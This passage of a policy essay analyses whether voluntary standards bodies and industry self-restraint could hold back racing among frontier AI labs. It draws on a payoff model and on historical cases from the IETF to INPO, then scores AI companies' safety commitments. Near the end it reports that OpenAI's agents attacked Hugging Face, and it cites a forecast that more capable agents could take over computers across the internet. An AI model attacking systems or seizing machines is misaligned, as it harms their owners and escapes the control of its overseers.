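- If the other lab races, racing yields 1 − pF. Holding back is better when 0 > 1 − pF, so pF must exceed 1.

Holding back is better for a lab, whatever the other lab does, only if p × F exceeds 2. With a penalty F of 10, the chance of detection p must be above 0.2. With a penalty of 4, it must be above 0.5, and a penalty of 2 or less is too small even if detection is certain. This is the earlier test for a binding rule, p × C > G, with C = F and G = 2.

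A weak penalty can produce an especially bad result. If the penalty, pF, is 1.5, a lab does better by racing when its rival holds back (a payoff of 3.5 rather than 3) and by holding back when its rival races (0 rather than −0.5). One lab will then probably race alone, while the other, which took the penalty more seriously or moved later, gets nothing.

Labs that face the same choice repeatedly can also sustain voluntary restraint without any penalty. Each can hold back until the other races, and then race in every later round. A lab that races first gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round, so it does at least as well by holding back if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Restraint breaks down if a lab can race unseen, or if one round of racing gives it a lead that its rival can never close.

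### What a member can lose by resigning

The calculation so far assumes that a lab must accept the penalty, F, but a member of a voluntary body can resign instead and lose only the value of its membership, V. A lab caught racing will choose the smaller loss, so the condition becomes p × (the smaller of F and V) > 2.

If the penalty F is 10 and the chance of detection p is 0.3, a lab that cannot leave faces an expected loss of 3, which is enough to make it hold back. If the lab can leave and membership is worth 4 to it, the expected loss falls to 1.2, and the lab races. Raising F to 100 would not change that result. The body would need either much better detection or a membership worth more than about 6.7 to the lab.

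A router maker that stops following the IETF's standards loses the ability to connect to other companies' equipment, and with it nearly all of its business. Few voluntary bodies offer anything so valuable. An AI company that leaves a safety consortium, for example, can still train and sell models.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) tried the same kind of process on a rule that cost companies money. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and several browser developers had founded the W3C in the mid-1990s because the IETF was moving too slowly for them, as Mueller and Yoo recount. In 2011 the W3C set up a Do Not Track working group that included browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates.

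The technical part of Do Not Track was easy. A browser with the setting switched on added the line "DNT: 1" whenever it requested a page, and websites and advertisers were supposed to respond by no longer recording the user's activity across different sites. But a site that ignored the line still loaded normally, and its advertisers kept earning money from the data.

US regulators called for a Do Not Track system in 2010, and members of Congress introduced bills. The advertising industry at first appeared willing. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups, promised at a White House event to honour browser signals. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default setting did not express a user's choice. The Alliance left the W3C's working group in September 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring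 the signal in 2014. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the specification.

Every term of the penalty condition was unfavourable. An advertiser that honoured the signal lost revenue to rivals that ignored it. Users could not see what happened to their data on a remote server, so p was low. The W3C could not fine anyone, and advertisers did not need to be members to sell advertisements.

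Money does not explain everything, because participants also disagreed about what "tracking" meant, but that definition determined how much revenue they would lose. The dispute over Microsoft's default also fits the financial explanation. Honouring the signal costs little when only a few privacy-minded users send it, but far more when a popular browser sends it for all its users.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works much the same way, but California's privacy law requires businesses to respect it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state allegations that included ignoring the signal.

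### ICANN's control of the root

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit company in California that does get businesses to follow costly rules. It coordinates the domain name system, which translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. The root zone, a small file at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .org, with the servers that hold its records. A company called a registry runs each of these domains.

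A registry that wants to run a general domain such as .org has to sign a contract with ICANN that requires it to pay fees, deposit backup copies of its data with a third party and follow the policies ICANN adopts. ICANN can end the contract after a serious breach and move the domain to another operator. It also accredits the registrars that sell individual names, and requires them to make their customers accept a procedure through which trademark owners can take over names registered in bad faith, though many of those customers would rather keep the names.

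Resigning would not help a registry. Other organisations run alternative roots, but very few networks consult them, so a registry outside ICANN's root would be selling names that most people could not reach. V is therefore close to the value of the registry's whole business.

ICANN's power comes from a coordination game. Network operators use its root because everyone else does, and no law requires most of them to. Every registry therefore needs to be listed in that root, and ICANN attaches conditions to the listing, including conditions that a registry would break if it could.

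The arrangement also limits how far ICANN can go. It has much weaker agreements with many of the organisations that run national domains. On 28 February 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the system. ICANN refused two days later, arguing that it had to stay neutral and that its mission did not include sanctions. If it had agreed, other governments might have started building their own roots, which could have fragmented the shared root that ICANN's power depends on.

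The US government also helped put ICANN in this position. ICANN worked under American oversight for its first 18 years, which gave networks and registries time to settle around one root. That oversight ended in October 2016, when the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN for the central functions lapse, so Hadfield and Freedman's description of ICANN as managing internet names under delegation from the US government is out of date. To build an equivalent for frontier AI, engineers would first need control of something that every developer must have. At present, companies own the chips, data centres and model weights.

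### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards in AI

Despite these limits, Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, argue that private standards are the most promising way to govern AI. They call this a "second-best" approach. The economist Harold Demsetz warned against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Mueller and Yoo apply his warning to AI, arguing that private standards should be compared with regulators as they really are.

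They argue that regulators will always know less than the companies. New AI PhDs have been able to earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which few agencies could pay. Regulators are also slow. The EU's lawmakers spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a particular use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less computing. Commentators concluded that the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

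People can also reject a bad standard if it is voluntary, but not if it is mandatory. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let law enforcement read encrypted communications. The government gave up after a researcher found serious flaws and few people adopted the chip. When adoption is voluntary, users can also test several standards against each other. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but users chose Wi-Fi because it was faster and had a longer range. Private standards can also spread across borders without a treaty.

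Mueller and Yoo still want government to punish companies that falsely claim to follow a standard, prevent firms from using standards against competitors, and help poorly funded groups take part. They also acknowledge the faults of existing bodies. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, admits participants only through national organisations and charges 199 Swiss francs for its main standard on managing AI.

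These arguments are stronger on who should write the technical details than on whether a developer would comply with a costly rule. Mueller and Yoo's conclusion is also broader than their comparison, which is mostly between private standards and traditional regulation and leaves out many mixed arrangements, such as statutes that give private standards legal force.

### Which AI problems resemble the internet's?

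Mueller and Yoo distinguish standards that make products compatible, which companies have good reason to adopt, from standards that add costs without an immediate benefit, such as rules against algorithmic bias. They also accept that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does. A model can still answer questions and write code if it ignores a safety standard, while a router is useless without the common protocol.

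The table sorts five AI matters by what a developer could expect if it departed from a common rule alone.

| Matter | Result of departing alone | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent protocols | Its agents cannot use other companies' tools or work with their agents | Coordination |
| Incident formats | Others struggle to compare its reports with those of other developers | Coordination, for a developer that is willing to report |
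| Test methods | Customers cannot compare its results with competitors' results | Mostly coordination, unless the common method makes its model look worse |
| Pacing | It gains a lead over developers that slow down | Restraint |
| Withholding a release | It wins customers from developers that wait | Restraint |

Agent protocols have already spread the way internet standards did. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. By the following April, both OpenAI and Google had announced support for it, although a competitor had written it and no law required them to use it. They had an incentive to support it because a model that could connect to more tools was worth more to their customers.

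Incident reporting and testing each involve both games. Developers have little reason to resist a common form with fields for the date, the model and the harm. They have more reason to resist filling it in after an embarrassing failure, because a developer that reports honestly may look worse than one that stays silent. Similarly, developers can agree on how to measure whether a model helps people make weapons, since each gains from comparable results, but they have more reason to fight over the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A technical body may therefore succeed in standardizing the form and the measurement while making no progress on a duty to report or a score that rules out release.

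The IETF's way of settling arguments also suits standards for measuring AI better than rules for restraining labs. Engineers can connect two products to see whether they work together, but no comparable test shows how long a lab should wait before training its next model. If a lab objects to the delay because it would lose customers, the group can't resolve that objection by correcting a technical error.

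### Can outside pressure supply the penalty?

The best reply open to Mueller and Yoo is that governments, courts and the public can penalize a company in the restraint game even if the standards body cannot. They can use a voluntary standard to judge what to expect of a careful company. In the notation above, p × F can therefore exceed 2 even if the body contributes nothing to it.

Mueller and Yoo point first to the threat of regulation. If companies adopt weak standards or ignore good ones, lawmakers may impose harsher rules, which gives companies a reason to adopt and follow good standards beforehand. They cite a study of corporate environmental policy by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) as evidence that such threats work.

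The threat of new regulation may not be enough to enforce pacing, because regulation falls on the whole industry while the gain from racing goes to one lab. Suppose regulation would reduce each lab's payoff by 5, and one lab's decision to race makes regulation 20 percentage points more likely. That lab's expected loss is 1, which is less than the 2 it gains by racing against a rival that holds back. A threat can also produce a promise without lasting compliance, as happened with Do Not Track. Advertisers made their promise while Congress was considering bills, and Congress never passed one. Hadfield and Freedman add that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules, in which case adopting a voluntary standard weakens the threat meant to enforce it.

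Liability is more promising because it falls on the company responsible. Someone injured by a carelessly built AI system may be able to sue its developer under existing law. Mueller and Yoo note that a court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not proof, that a company took reasonable care. That gives developers a reason to follow standards on testing, security or bias even when doing so attracts no customers. Liability does less for pacing, because a lab that races may make a disaster more likely without injuring anyone who could sue. If the disaster happens, the damage may be far greater than the company can pay. Liability is also a form of legal force, so a standard that depends on it works differently from the IETF's standards.

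Public anger is the remaining pressure on companies. Mueller and Yoo imagine that AI companies move to a lenient standards body while academics and civil society groups stay behind and write stricter rules. Companies that chose the weaker rules would risk a backlash, and perhaps legislation. This could work if customers understood the difference and had somewhere else to go, but most internet users never noticed when the advertisers walked out of the Do Not Track group.

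Engineers could instead copy ICANN and attach burdensome rules to something that developers need for coordination. For example, if AI agents came to rely on one shared directory to identify each other, its operator could refuse to list any developer that broke certain safety rules. That might influence how companies release and run their agents, but it would give the operator no power over training runs or models used only internally, because neither needs a directory entry.

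## When has self-restraint by scientists and industries held?

Honouring Do Not Track would have cost advertisers money, and nobody could force them to. In other fields, scientists and companies have held back even though a colleague or competitor could gain by going ahead. Physicists kept discoveries about nuclear fission out of print, geneticists postponed experiments, and American power companies let outside inspectors grade their nuclear plants. Chemical companies also promised to clean up their factories, but this achieved much less.

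### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and soon feared that it could produce a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

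In January 1939 Szilard learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were testing this possibility at Columbia University in New York, and so was a team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris.

Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" He thought a bomb was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March, days after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, he agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues, and the Columbia group asked *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's friends then won promises of support from physicists in Washington and Britain. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the editors would delay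 printing them.

The plan also needed Joliot-Curie, who refused in early April. Weart reconstructs the French team's reasons from letters and interviews. They believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before a bomb. They might also lose research funding if another group published first. And they doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees without official standing. Fermi had written to Paris in February without mentioning secrecy, and an American news service had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already made the French team's discovery.

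The French team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The Columbia physicists had already given up on secrecy and asked for their own papers to be printed.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government declined to intervene, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper and pressed others to do the same. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He kept the result secret only after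 George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to. German scientists later reached the wrong conclusion about carbon and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published research that was a step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government participation.

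Breit succeeded partly because a few editors could hold back nearly every important paper. He also promised that the papers would eventually be published with their original dates, so authors who waited would still get the credit and had less reason to publish early. But the war probably mattered most. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

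### The Franck Report

By 1945 the US government controlled the bomb project, and physicists could no longer stop the work by withholding papers. According to the CERN Courier, scientists at the University of Chicago tried to warn policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many countries would be able to build one.

In June, a committee of Chicago scientists that was led by James Franck and included Szilard put the argument in writing. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to negotiate. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Four scientists who advised the government, including Fermi and Lawrence, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

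The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, so the prediction of an arms race was right. But the committee had no power to delay the attack on Japan, and the government could cite equally eminent physicists who disagreed with it.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. By the summer of 1973 researchers had given *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes for antibiotic resistance. Some scientists feared that such experiments might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one.

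In July 1974, Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had considered the risks. Many scientists protested, and any laboratory that knew the technique could have gone ahead. Yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

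The letter asked for relatively little, since it covered only some experiments and the conference was seven months away. Berg had already put off related experiments in his own laboratory, so he was asking rivals to make a sacrifice like his own. Little commercial money was at stake either, as Genentech, one of the first companies to build its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

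In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at a conference at Asilomar, California. Most agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued halt to the most dangerous. They had no means of enforcing the agreement. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

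The National Institutes of Health issued its own, stricter guidelines than the Asilomar terms that June, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

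The guidelines were not law, but NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the work they funded. The scientists had managed a short pause and a first set of rules by themselves, but the funding condition kept the rules in force after enthusiasm for them faded, and bound grant-holders who had never agreed to them.

Privately funded work remained outside this arrangement. In his *Summary Statement* to a Senate subcommittee (1977), Fredrickson said federal officials had examined existing laws and found that no combination of them clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978. Scientists lobbied against them, and none reached a floor vote in either chamber.

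Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The prospect of legislation probably encouraged them, and some states and cities had passed their own rules. But a company that wanted NIH to review its work had to reveal its plans, and Fredrickson acknowledged that NIH had limited ability to protect trade secrets.

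Researchers also had to give up less as they found that the risks were smaller than they had feared. In 1981 NIH exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which researchers used in about 80 percent of studies. David Baltimore, who had helped to write the 1974 letter, proposed the same year that the guidelines become entirely voluntary. Johnson reports that NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The case therefore does not show whether companies would have given up a profitable technique for decades if it had proved dangerous.

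### Responsible Care without sanctions

Chemical companies had a more immediate commercial reason to organise. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and people living away from the plants barely distinguished good companies from bad ones.

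The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices, but each company chose its own targets. A promise to reduce waste could mean redesigning a production process or using less paper in the office. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had not done so by the late 1990s.

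*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Federal law required the facilities to report their toxic emissions each year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

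Companies whose plants were dirtier than their peers' were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period studied, so a trade body that looked only at its members' emissions could have mistaken the industry-wide decline for its own success.

The difference between members and non-members was small, and no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test is less informative than it sounds, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox therefore warn against firmly concluding that Responsible Care slowed its members down, but are more confident that it did not speed them up. Their data do not cover the programme's other aims,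 such as preventing accidents.

They attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. A company with a poor record could join to improve its image and then do little, because outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. The association relied on advice and embarrassment, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how severely competitors could punish one another.

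In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's later, more favourable findings that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals, and that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. The first finding suggests that the programme improved. The second is harder to interpret, because a scheme that only made dirty companies look cleaner could also raise share prices.

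### Peer review at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident halted nuclear development in the United States, although only one company had caused it. Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every plant. A company could still try to save money on training or maintenance and rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation.

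INPO sends a team to each plant, usually about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who watch operators at work and know where problems tend to be. INPO discusses the findings with the company's chief executive and gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It shows the grades to the industry's other chief executives, but not to the public.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts the chief executive of a badly run plant in a room with people whose businesses an accident there could ruin. Rees (1994) calls this arrangement communitarian regulation in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, credited INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives.

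Plants face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. A slide presentation by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that hold plants to account, and the industry's own mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The commentator Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal rules require owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so leaving INPO could put a plant's right to operate at risk. This makes INPO membership far more valuable than membership in most voluntary bodies.

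Companies also share the cost of a disaster more directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, the owners of all US reactors must contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and can order one to shut down. According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked a public order from the NRC.

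INPO's contribution is difficult to measure. Claims Journal reports that US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. But this measures reliability more directly than safety, and regulation and management also changed over those decades. Members can't be compared with non-members, as they were in the chemical study, because every US nuclear power company belongs to INPO.

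### The cases compared

The table applies the six conditions to the longest-lasting version of each scheme, so the first column covers Breit's censorship committee rather than Szilard's failed campaign of 1939 or the Franck Report.

| Condition | Fission secrecy from 1940 | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Authors in American journals | Federally funded researchers; companies by choice | Members only, with about a third of facilities | Every US nuclear power company |
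| Access to information | Papers before publication | Reports to NIH or local safety committees | Companies' own assessments | Inspections inside the plant |
| Power to stop | Over papers, but not experiments | NIH could refuse funds and bar some funded experiments | None | None directly; the NRC could close a plant |
| Sanctions | Delayed publication | Loss of grants | Expulsion, never used | Poor grades, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC |
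| Independence | Physicists judged other physicists' work | NIH both funded and policed the research | Chemical executives ran the association | Industry money, but a separate staff and a public regulator |
| Legitimacy | Wartime support from scientists, without public debate | Public hearings and, later, more lay members on the committee | Public distrust, which the programme was meant to reduce | Support from executives and the NRC, but secret grades |

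Responsible Care had neither an outside check nor a credible penalty. INPO and the NIH guidelines had both, and in each case a public agency supplied the heaviest penalty. The secrecy of 1940 is an exception, since it held without a government order. But journal editors already controlled the publication that physicists wanted, and a world war had persuaded most physicists that secrecy was necessary.

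### How closely do these cases resemble frontier AI?

Frontier AI has few leading developers, so it resembles fission research in 1939 or American nuclear power more than the chemical industry, with its 1,500 companies. A small group can negotiate more easily, but Joliot-Curie's refusal showed that one holdout can defeat an agreement when publication cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights could likewise defeat an agreement among all the others. Leading AI developers also work in both the United States and China, whereas INPO's members all answer to one national regulator.

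Outsiders would notice a prohibited release, just as physicists noticed the Berkeley paper. A prohibited training run inside a company's own data centre would be harder to detect. Outsiders could compare pollution from chemical plants only because the law required factories to report it, and INPO finds hidden problems at nuclear plants by sending in inspectors. An AI body would need similar access to training runs and to companies' internal use of their models.

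Commercial pressure is the biggest difference between frontier AI and the two most successful cases. The geneticists who stopped work in 1974 risked losing credit for discoveries, but few had products to sell. In 1979 most American power companies were regulated monopolies, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to a competitor. King and Lenox note that Rees listed this limited competition among the conditions for INPO's success. Chemical companies did compete, and AI developers compete for customers, staff and investment with even more at stake.

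A serious accident at one AI company could hurt all of them by causing public anger or new laws. Bhopal had harmed the whole chemical industry's reputation, but this shared damage did not make Responsible Care succeed. Companies could still leave the work to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this problem free riding.

INPO counters free riding partly through insurance. No law like the Price-Anderson Act makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, and Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law sets clearer rules on liability. For now, an AI company that left a body like INPO would lose much less than a nuclear power company would.

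## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

Several of the largest AI developers belong to an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, but the industry has no equivalent of INPO. These companies have also made public promises about safety, some to the White House and some on their own initiative. Outsiders struggle to tell whether the companies have kept these promises, because most came with no way to check them.

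### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to implement frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out which dangerous capabilities they will look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. It also gives members a channel for sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credited only seven of 16 AI companies with belonging to a body that shares such information, mostly because of their Forum membership.

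Sharing warnings is close to a coordination game, because a developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards loses little by telling other developers and gains when they do the same.

The Forum is much less useful when a rule would drive away a member's customers. It cannot fine a company, inspect its training runs or order it to delay a release. A company that resigned would lose little more than a useful source of information. The Forum's membership is also incomplete: at the end of 2024, its six members did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

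### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous weaknesses, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
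4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. help people identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
7. research risks to society;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Their scope was narrower than the list suggests, because the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any available at the time. The September text applied instead to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

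Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

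The average score was 53 percent, and no company met all 30 indicators.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73–83% | OpenAI (83), Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73) |
| 50–67% | Amazon and Meta (67), IBM (53), Nvidia and Salesforce (50) |
| 37–43% | Cohere (43), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37) |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies did best on identifying AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent. Many passed only because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that made such models still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway.

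The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they report. No company scored above 67 percent, so even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would have been under 21 percent. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

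### What the scores measure

A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company that guards its weights closely but keeps its methods secret therefore gets no points, while one that publishes an impressive security policy gets full marks even if its staff ignore it. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for most of the other subjects, so the low score for weights may partly reflect caution about disclosure.

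Some high scores are generous because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed companies' behavior. The six Forum members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent, but the members include the biggest frontier developers, which had more to publish and faced more public scrutiny. Several of the others develop few models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. Nobody has data on AI companies comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care.

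Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review. It relied on the companies' own answers, which six of the first seven signatories provided. She found evidence of work on testing and watermarking but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public. Her findings broadly agree with the later scores.

The study is most useful as evidence about accountability. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, a careful reader often could not tell from their websites whether they had kept their promises. So p, the chance that a company would face consequences for a breach, was low. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

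### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. This was close to the hardest promise to keep in the restraint game, because it committed Anthropic to stopping even if its rivals did not.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the pledge conditional. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

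The policy's argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

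Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The new condition does remove much of the pledge's force, because the promise now applies mainly when a company has a comfortable lead and would lose least by pausing. If two developers are level and each has a pledge like Anthropic's, neither has to stop, although each has the most reason to cut corners in a close race. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, doubts the remaining assurance too. He sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe development was impossible and then stop.

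In Anthropic's defence, an unconditional pledge is of little use if the company would abandon it under pressure, and Anthropic announced the change openly. It has also slowed some of its own work since then without waiting for its rivals. In November it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety, and imposed an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities.

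These steps are real restraint, but Anthropic chose how long they last and can end them at any time. The February change shows that a company can escape a promise to itself without breaking it, by rewriting its policy before a crisis without any outsider's consent.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems had begun to speed up the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay includes no calculation to support this personal forecast.

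Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from current models, so he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

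His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations, access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

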